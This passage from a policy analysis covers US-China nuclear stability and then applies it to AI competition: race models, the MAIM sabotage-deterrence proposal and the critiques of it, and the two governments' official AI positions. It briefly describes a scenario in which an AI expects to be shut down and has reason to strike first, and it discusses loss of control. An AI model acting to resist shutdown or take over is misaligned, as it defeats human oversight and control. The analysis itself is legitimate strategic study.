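Chinese experts have repeatedly asked the United States to publicly acknowledge mutual vulnerability and accept that it will last. According to Santoro, they called the American refusal the main obstacle to official talks. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who thought that if Washington could not answer the simple question of whether it accepts mutual vulnerability, "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship".

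In 2012 an advisory board told the State Department that mutual vulnerability with China was a "fact of life", but no administration has said so formally. American participants in unofficial talks have told their Chinese counterparts that the United States accepts it tacitly. According to Roberts, they said the United States had not gone further because a formal commitment would trouble American allies and because American acceptance depended on how China behaved.

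Roberts thinks that the United States should accept that it is vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. No available technology would let it escape that retaliation, and if interceptors ever stopped every ballistic missile, China could use other means of delivery. A China that feared losing its missiles might also fire them early in a crisis. He thinks accepting vulnerability means leaving China confident that it can retaliate, so the United States would have to forgo any combination of conventional weapons and missile defences that could take that confidence away. He would rather the two countries reach an understanding through long, high-level talks than rely on a presidential statement, which the next president could drop. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official, suggests that the United States accept its vulnerability in return for China being open about how large a force it plans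 to build.

Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the phrase has no agreed meaning. He asks how many American cities China would need to be able to destroy, and whether it would need to be able to do so even after an American first strike. If so, Chinese diplomats could object to American offensive missiles as well as to interceptors. Each side would also have an incentive to define it to suit itself. The United States could call itself vulnerable if one warhead might get through, while China could insist on a hundred.

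He also doubts that the American refusal to acknowledge vulnerability to China caused China's build-up. The United States had never acknowledged it, yet the Chinese arsenal grew slowly for decades before suddenly speeding up. This is a good objection to the claim that the refusal alone caused the build-up, but a weaker one to the claim that the refusal made other changes, such as better interceptors and more accurate conventional missiles, look more threatening.

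The most influential objection in Washington has come from allies. Japanese experts fear that if neither the United States nor China dares to use nuclear weapons, China will feel freer to use force below that level, an effect known as the stability-instability paradox. Masashi Murano, a Japanese defence analyst, points to the East China Sea, where China's coast guard, more than twice the size of Japan's, chases Japanese fishing boats. He adds that limiting US missile defences to reassure China would also leave the United States more exposed to North Korea. Another Japanese analyst, Sugio Takahashi, notes that the Soviet Union built up its forces and invaded Afghanistan in the years after the ABM Treaty. But the build-up had begun well before the treaty, and the order of events does not show that the treaty made Moscow bolder.

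China already knows that its missiles can reach American cities. If that knowledge makes it bolder, the harm will come whether or not the United States acknowledges this in a statement. A statement could still matter if China or Japan took it as a sign that the United States would back down in a crisis. Its value to China would also be limited, because it would not stop a later president from building more interceptors.

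The Soviet Union never got an American statement acknowledging mutual vulnerability either. In Santoro's volume, Heather Williams examines the two documents most often cited as such acknowledgements. In the Basic Principles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, the two governments agreed that there was no alternative to "peaceful coexistence". In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Neither text mentions mutual vulnerability, and at the 1985 summit Reagan told Gorbachev that there was something "uncivilized" about relying on it. Nixon and Reagan avoided plainer language partly because of allies and domestic critics, as later presidents have done with China. But Moscow got a treaty limiting American interceptors, which protected its ability to retaliate better than any statement could have.

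### Two decades of talks

American and Chinese scientists began meeting regularly to discuss arms control around 1990. In 2008 the US National Academies and a group of Chinese scientists published a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms, so that negotiators would know when the two sides used a word differently. From 2004 to 2019 the Pacific Forum and its partners ran a regular dialogue that officials attended in a private capacity. Santoro calls it "the only show in town". Each side learned a good deal about the other's thinking, but the dialogue did not lead to official negotiations.

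Part of the reason, as Santoro describes it, was that China wanted trust before dialogue, while the United States wanted dialogue in order to build trust. Costlow points out that Beijing would not talk until Washington acknowledged vulnerability, but Washington could not find out what Beijing meant by vulnerability without talking.

In November 2021 President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in a video call, and Biden's national security adviser said afterwards that they had agreed to look at starting talks on strategic stability. Officials from the two governments met in Washington on 6 November 2023, where the Americans asked for more openness about Chinese forces and for practical steps to reduce risks. They did not meet again, and in July 2024 China suspended the talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension fits China's broad view of stability. American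 officials wanted to keep nuclear talks separate from other disputes, and thought that China was giving up a safety measure to make a political point.

Some cooperation continued after the talks were suspended. In September 2024, China warned Washington before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Warning a rival of a missile test is a standard confidence-building measure, and no agreement required China to do so.

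In November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that made little change to its policy. The government repeated its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, promised to keep its arsenal at the minimum that national security required, and said that the United States and Russia had the main responsibility for disarmament because they had most of the weapons.

### A larger arsenal and Golden Dome

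That minimum has risen quickly. In early 2022 the Federation of American Scientists put the Chinese arsenal at about 350 warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) put it at about 620 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, and believe it is growing faster than any other country's. Yeni Şafak's *Asian nuclear powers expand arsenals as China adds warheads* (2026) reports an increase of only 20 warheads during 2025, but also reports that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into silos in the north. Russia and the United States still have around 83 percent of the world's usable warheads, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm.

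Before researchers found the new silo fields, Talmadge (2019) judged in *China and Nuclear Weapons* that China was mainly trying to make its small force harder to destroy. The silos can serve the same purpose. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of 250 silos would need 500 warheads, nearly a third of what New START allowed the United States to deploy. But Murano notes that the missiles probably meant for these silos can each carry several warheads. By the logic of the 1990 American-Soviet statement, that makes them tempting targets and would give China a reason to fire them on warning of an attack.

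Zhao's 2024 paper stresses a political motive, the belief that a bigger arsenal will make the United States treat China with more respect. In July 2021 an editorial in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that enough nuclear weapons to deter the United States would be "the foundation of national will" in a war over Taiwan. This is one editorial in a combative newspaper, but it describes what Japan fears. *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China* (Zhao, 2022) warned that the competition would be much harder to contain if China wanted forces for managing escalation as well as a secure second strike.

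American missile defence plans changed just as sharply. From the 1990s on, successive administrations told China that American homeland defences were not meant to stop a large Chinese attack. Costlow cited these assurances in 2022 as proof that China could not be reassured. President Trump abandoned the assurances in January 2025, when he ordered work on what became Golden Dome. Some of its interceptors would orbit the earth and hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they release warheads or decoys. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion.

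The Chinese foreign ministry replied that Golden Dome would turn space into a battlefield, and urged the United States to abandon it. Rust (2026) finds in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* that Chinese experts increasingly worry that Washington no longer cares about nuclear stability. Golden Dome makes Chinese fears about earlier and smaller systems look more reasonable, though it cannot have caused China's build-up, which was under way by 2021.

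China could probably offset the orbiting interceptors for less than they cost. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are above northern China at any moment. If one in fifty were within range, to take an illustrative ratio, the United States would need fifty more interceptors for every extra missile that China could launch at the same time. McNamara made the same argument about Nike-X in 1966, and it is stronger here because most of the interceptors would be out of range at any given moment.

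### What 2026 has produced

Trump and Xi met several times in 2026 and agreed to build what Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to build a constructive relationship of strategic stability* (2026) calls a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Stability here has its Chinese political meaning, which has little to do with missiles.

The nuclear contacts were more modest. American and Chinese officials met quietly at international gatherings to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In October, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Later that month, the Chinese embassy in Washington said arms control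 talks were possible if the United States created the right conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests (Sputnik).

When the three presidents promised a nuclear dialogue in Shenzhen in November, Xi did not repeat China's old demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. That omission does not show that China has dropped the demand. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he cut the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons. Trump is an unreliable source on private conversations, but if his account is right, the offer resembles one that China made at the United Nations in 1982. China said then that it would join disarmament talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half.

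### How China's case differs from the Soviet one

American and Chinese experts have talked unofficially for longer than American and Soviet experts had when SALT opened in 1969, but China and the United States have had little official contact on arms control. The SALT delegations negotiated for two and a half years, and their successors continued for most of the next two decades. American and Chinese arms control officials had one formal meeting, in November 2023.

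The balance of forces also gives China a reason to delay talks. The Soviet Union agreed to negotiate only when it had nearly caught up in missiles. The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, roughly six times as many as China, so a freeze would preserve an even bigger lead than the one Kosygin faced. China denies that it wants to match the American total, and it might feel secure enough to negotiate long before reaching it. Roberts suspects that even China's leaders may not know how large a force they want.

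In 1972 each side could also offer to limit a programme that the other wanted to stop. The Americans gave up most of Safeguard, and the Soviet Union accepted a freeze on missile launchers. The closest equivalent now would be a limit on Golden Dome in return for a limit on Chinese missiles. Trump has shown no interest in limiting Golden Dome, and American planners would have to count Russian missiles as well as Chinese ones. Beijing wants to discuss Taiwan and no first use, which the United States does not consider subjects for arms control.

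China, the weaker side, has asked the United States to promise not to try to escape retaliation, the same thing Andropov defended in 1983. The request is consistent with a belief in mutual vulnerability, but also with self-interest. China's own missile defences would be better evidence of what it believes. It is building a system to protect its territory from missiles, and it has not explained how large a defence it thinks mutual vulnerability allows.

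## Theories of what would make AI competition stable

Writers who apply the language of nuclear stability to AI worry about three dangers. Military AI might weaken nuclear deterrence. A race to build more powerful AI might push developers to neglect safety. And a government might sabotage or attack a rival's AI programme to stop the rival from gaining a decisive lead. Only the threat to deterrence closely resembles the problem that Schelling and Wohlstetter worked on in the 1950s.

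### Three dangers and two kinds of stability

Military AI's effect on nuclear weapons matters mainly for crisis stability. Qi Haotian of Peking University, in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel that it had to "use it or lose it". In the earlier example, each of China's twenty missiles had a 5 percent chance of surviving an American first strike, so there was a 64 percent chance that at least one would survive. If AI cut each missile's chance to 1 percent, the chance that at least one survived would fall to 18 percent. Having 250 missiles would raise that chance to 92 percent, which would give China a reason to keep building. These figures assume that each missile's survival is independent of the others', but an attacker who learned to find one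 hidden missile might soon find most of them.

Nobody knows whether AI will make such an attack possible. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees much hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

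The race to build stronger AI is partly a question of arms-race stability. Qi describes both countries spending more because each fears falling behind, and warns that they could "win the race but lose security". But a missile race mostly endangers the other side, whereas a developer that loses control of its own AI also harms itself. Neither kind of nuclear stability covers this. The nearest Cold War equivalent is an accidental launch, but an AI, unlike a missile, could have aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues describe a version of Schelling's burglar problem in which people fear that an AI will take over, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each has a reason to act first.

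Sabotaging a rival's AI programme does not quite fit either kind of stability. In Schelling's account, frightened governments attack because they expect to be attacked at any moment. A government that sabotages an AI project expects to be much weaker later, so it acts while it still can. The arms race creates the crisis, because the faster a rival advances, the less time a government has to stop it.

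### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure to neglect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

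Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety, *s*, by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* is at least *en*.

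The formulas for the model's three information cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams and more enmity generally raise the risk. The risk falls when capability counts for more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. The teams are safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows a rival is just behind. But more information sometimes lowers the risk, as in the third row, where two less hostile teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only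 its own.

This result complicates attempts to copy nuclear arms control, which relied on each side counting the other's missiles. But the model is about information on capability, and two governments could in principle check each other's safety practices without learning who was ahead. The model also leaves out sabotage and binding agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects.

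An experiment thirteen years later gives the model some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between Safe and Unsafe development over at least five rounds. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Unsafe choices also added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

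Both predictions they had registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns among the 338 players, they found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after an opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The setback hurt only the player who had been careless, so the experiment does not test how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

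### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other governments would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the expectation of sabotage should deter any government from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

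The United States and China would mainly deter each other, though a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, could also threaten sabotage. Sabotage would begin with covert interference in the training of AI systems. If that failed, a government could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The three authors wanted governments to agree on this order of escalation, so that each could recognise a warning and back down. They also suggested building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

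For the threat to work, each side must be able to see what the other is doing. The most important activity to detect is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. Spies would look for signs of it in a rival's chips, computing power, data centres and the work of its leading scientists. Inspections might later replace some of the spying.

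Despite the name, MAIM works very differently from nuclear deterrence, because it needs each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable. In Schelling's terms, each country would have a first-strike capability against the other's projects. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them. A country that loses a data centre would still have its nuclear forces, though, so it is under less pressure to strike first than a country that is about to lose its missiles.

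### When a follower would turn to sabotage

An example with invented numbers shows why observation matters so much. Suppose a country that is behind in AI would lose 100 if its rival's lead proved decisive. Sabotage would certainly work, but the country would lose 20 through retaliation and other harm. If it thinks there is a chance *p* that the lead will prove decisive, its average loss from waiting is 100*p*, so it should choose sabotage once it puts that chance above 20 percent. The threshold for striking first follows the same reasoning, except that here the country fears losing its position rather than an imminent attack.

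Suppose the leading country thinks the chance is 5 percent, while the follower thinks it is 50 percent. The leader assumes the follower expects to lose only 5 by waiting, so it sees no reason for the follower to accept a loss of 20 from sabotage. But the follower expects to lose 50 by waiting, so it prefers sabotage. The leader will not see this danger, even if it is right about its own technology.

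The leader can change the follower's calculation in several ways:

| What the leader does | Follower's loss if the lead is decisive | Cost of sabotage | Follower acts above | Follower's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 20% | 50% | Sabotage |
| Protects its data centres | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% | Waits |
| Protects them, which alarms the follower | 100 | 60 | 60% | 70% | Sabotage |
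| Makes a believable promise not to exploit its lead | 30 | 20 | 67% | 50% | Waits |

If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold in the first row would double to 40 percent. Dispersed computing could therefore make a follower more willing to wait, unless it chose a more destructive method.

The two governments could easily form such different estimates. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips for a push towards superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. He also describes how analysts could miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing than its American rivals, so a count of chips would have given little warning.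 A channel for explaining AI incidents might prevent some false alarms. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel that Washington proposed in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure, since it would not limit either side's AI.

### Red lines, dispersed computing and escalation

David Abecassis objected to MAIM within weeks in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thinks fully automated research comes too late to serve as a red line, because a country that has reached it may be days or weeks from a decisive advantage. He adds that AI takes over research gradually, so there is no clear moment when a country crosses the line. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a government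 needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack if it were destructive enough, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about vague threats, but a laboratory could automate its research without anyone outside noticing, whereas everyone would notice a power cut across the United States.

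Critics also doubt that sabotage could stop a large programme. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Abecassis adds that a developer can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those within its reach. In the war games Abecassis had taken part in, the two countries sabotaged each other covertly and both kept developing AI, but more slowly, though he says he had seen only a few games.

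Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects are still easy targets. They need huge data centres, which are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Their supply chains are fragile, and security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right for now, but a government that felt threatened would start to disperse and protect its computing, so the threat of attack would weaken just as the projects became more dangerous.

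The RAND critics' more basic objection is that a country loses its AI project whether it obeys the threat and gives the project up or defies the threat and is sabotaged. Since the two outcomes are about equally bad, an ambitious government might as well try. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still be useful, because it would make dangerous methods more expensive and push a determined rival towards safer ones.

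Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected MAIM to produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other obsessively and might start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is true of the temptation to attack, but if governments publicly accepted sabotage as a normal response, officials would find it easier to propose and harder to rule out.

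Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's laboratories had started an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI.

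### Whether a lead compounds

Much of this disagreement depends on how far AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time the other country reaches the same point, the leader will have done work that would have taken five years at the old pace. If research becomes only 1.2 times faster, the leader will have done about seven months' worth. A government might reasonably fear permanent defeat in the first case, but would have little reason to in the second.

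The heads of the leading American laboratories have described the faster case as a real possibility. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to make better AI. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Both men have an interest in making the leading laboratory look very valuable, but a foreign government cannot safely ignore what they say. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of this feedback were arguably visible, because AI coding agents had become so important in AI engineering.

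Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to be gradual and uneven. An AI might be brilliant at some tasks and mediocre at others, and factories and laboratories would still need years to turn its ideas into weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also questioned whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that supremacy would depend on the gap between the two countries, and that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not by itself be enough.

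If leads in AI compound, preventive attack is a serious danger and MAIM addresses the right problem, even if sabotage is a poor solution. If they do not, a follower has little reason to attack, and the pressure to neglect safety matters more. The two governments could also disagree about whether leads compound, and a follower that believed they do might attack a leader that believed they do not.

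### Restraint, resilience and trust

Later papers consider sources of stability other than the threat of sabotage. The most pessimistic is *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks, with a nuclear standoff. Let *D* be the damage from a failed first strike and *π* the chance that the strike succeeds. If we ignore the cost of preparing the strike, it is worth attempting only when the prize for success exceeds (1 − *π*)*D*/*π*. This threshold rises with *D*, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. The prize must be worth more than the damage if the chance of success is even, and more than nine times the damage if the chance is 10 percent.

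In the paper's AI race, this relationship disappears. A country that waits is no safer, because its rival may cause the disaster anyway, so even a much worse disaster gives it no extra reason to hold back. This conclusion assumes that one country's restraint has no effect on the other, but agreements are meant to create that effect.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how other researchers came to question this assumption. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the race to superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds the possibility that winning would do a country more harm than good, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium. A shared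 doctrine would be most useful in a trust dilemma, because both countries would already have an interest in restraint, but each would need to know that the other saw the danger in the same way.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could promise not to abuse a decisive lead. Rivals would find the promise hard to believe if they were sure that America would gain such a lead and exploit it. If they were unsure, reassurance might keep their fear below the level at which they would attack, as in the last row of the sabotage example. But even if rivals believe the promise at first, they may stop believing it once America has overwhelming power.

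Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would combine this with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for society against AI-assisted terrorism and cyberattacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making American AI systems more resilient, whatever course the race takes. These plans would reduce the reward for sabotage, but they do little to stop developers from neglecting safety. Rendall and colleagues would make preventing that neglect the first priority. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race.

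### What would play the part of missile defence

The closest equivalent to missile defence is probably the protection of AI projects. Mazarr wants to conceal, disperse and harden them so that nobody can gain by attacking first, and he compares the result to the secure retaliation that kept the peace in the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening a project could look like a drastic escalation, because it would take away a rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, adds that if projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of a missile attack.

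Nuclear theory supports both views, since it favoured defending missile silos but not cities. A data centre does not fit neatly into either category. It may run the computers that a country needs to recover from an attack, in which case protecting it should worry nobody. It may also be training a system that could find the rival's submarines. It could switch from one job to the other without any change visible to a satellite.

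Even ordinary computer security can be both stabilising and destabilising. A laboratory that stops spies from stealing its models also keeps those models away from terrorists, which both governments should want. But some analysts think espionage would quickly wipe out any lead, so a country that is behind might find its rival's poor security reassuring. AI that searches for software flaws may also have both effects, since its owner can use it to repair its own systems or to attack someone else's.

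One country may see its lead in AI as protection while the other sees it as a threat, but a treaty could not limit that lead as the ABM Treaty limited interceptors, because there is no agreed way to measure it. Abecassis suggests controlling advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power instead. These would be the equivalent of the large ABM radars, which were slow to build and hard to hide. But as DeepSeek's success shows, better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. A limit on computing power would therefore have to become stricter over time to have the same effect, whereas the ABM negotiators could set a fixed limit on the power and size of a radar.

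## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed about AI, 2019–2026

The United States and China have not agreed in writing on what would make AI competition unstable. They share a few fears, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Their official positions are nearly opposite on whether it is dangerous for one country to be far ahead.

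### What China counts as destabilising

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. Lonergan quotes the dangers it lists, including "strategic miscalculation", the loss of "strategic mutual trust" and damage to "global strategic balance and stability". American officials could accept most of that list. But China also asks major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Meeting this demand would restrict the leading country more than the one behind, much as meeting China's objections to American missile defence would.

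In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for joint efforts to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI. It also opposed dividing countries by ideology and forming exclusive groups to hold others back. On 16 November 2026 a reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive blocs (China News Service, 2026).

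Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a possible threat to the regime and the Communist Party. Chinese rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Beijing would see a chatbot that freely discussed the 1989 Tiananmen killings as a security problem, though it would be an ordinary product in California.

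### What the United States counts as destabilising

American officials have worried most about losing their lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 treated global technological dominance as a matter of national security. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

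The government has also named more specific dangers. In its 2022 nuclear review, it promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Bessent was working with the eleven largest American banks to repair weaknesses in their software because of what Anthropic's Mythos model and future rival models could do (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

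The table sets the two governments' positions side by side.

| Subject | Washington | Beijing | Agreement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Covers the information behind a decision as well | Accepts it for the decision itself | Yes, for the decision, since November 2024 |
| Misuse by third parties | Keep the strongest models away from non-state actors | Stop terrorists and criminals from using AI | In principle |
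| Serious accidents | Prompt warnings between governments | AI must stay under human control | An incident channel, details unpublished |
| Chip exports | Restrict them for national security | Restrictions hold other countries back | None |
| Who leads | An American lead is safer | Nobody should seek absolute military advantage | None |
| Regime security | Not a reason to limit AI | A central reason to control it | None |
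| Taiwan | A separate subject | The most important issue between the two countries | None |

Even where the two governments' positions overlap, their interests sometimes conflict. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. A rule that kept strong models away from non-state actors would therefore restrict the Chinese companies more.

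The disagreement over who leads is harder to resolve. Chinese officials present American superiority as a danger to everyone, but China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. This suggests that Beijing objects to an American lead more than to leads in general. Washington likewise objects to a Chinese lead while seeking its own. Neither government gives the other a reason to feel safe when behind, and in the earlier sabotage example the follower attacked out of fear.

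### The scholars' glossary

Unofficial talks began well before the official ones. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought together former officials, retired officers and engineers to discuss AI and national security. They also compiled a shared glossary of AI terms.

The phrase "autonomous weapon" shows why they needed one. The Pentagon uses it for any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take them beyond what their makers expected. Hardly any weapon an army would want meets all five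 criteria. The two governments could therefore sign a ban on autonomous weapons and still disagree about which weapons it covered.

A glossary can reveal such a misunderstanding before negotiators build an agreement on it, but it can't make either government change its definition.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each side had named as a danger something the other was doing deliberately. The two delegations did not meet again while Biden was president.

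In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the two governments' first common position on AI and nuclear weapons. China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington four months earlier, but it was still willing to discuss nuclear risk as part of talks about AI.

The two governments probably gave up little by making this commitment, since neither is known to have wanted a computer to decide on nuclear war. It is also narrower than the American policy of 2022, because it covers only the decision and not the information behind it. If an AI system analysed radar and satellite data and reported an incoming attack with 95 percent confidence, and a president had ten minutes to respond, a person would still make the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but would have almost no way of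 checking the report. Schelling modelled this kind of error in 1958, using the example of radars that mistake seagulls for bombers. Neither government could inspect the other's command systems to see whether it was keeping its word.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He believed China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead (Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026)). He also said the government would adopt American best practices and values for AI and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal. Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role in setting such rules.

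Both governments afterwards used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The table draws on Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, who compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*.

| Subject | The White House's account | The Chinese government's account |
|---|---|---|
| What stability requires | "Fairness and reciprocity" | Competition within "proper limits", and respect for each side's "core interests" and path of development |
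| Taiwan | Not mentioned | The "most important issue"; mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts" |
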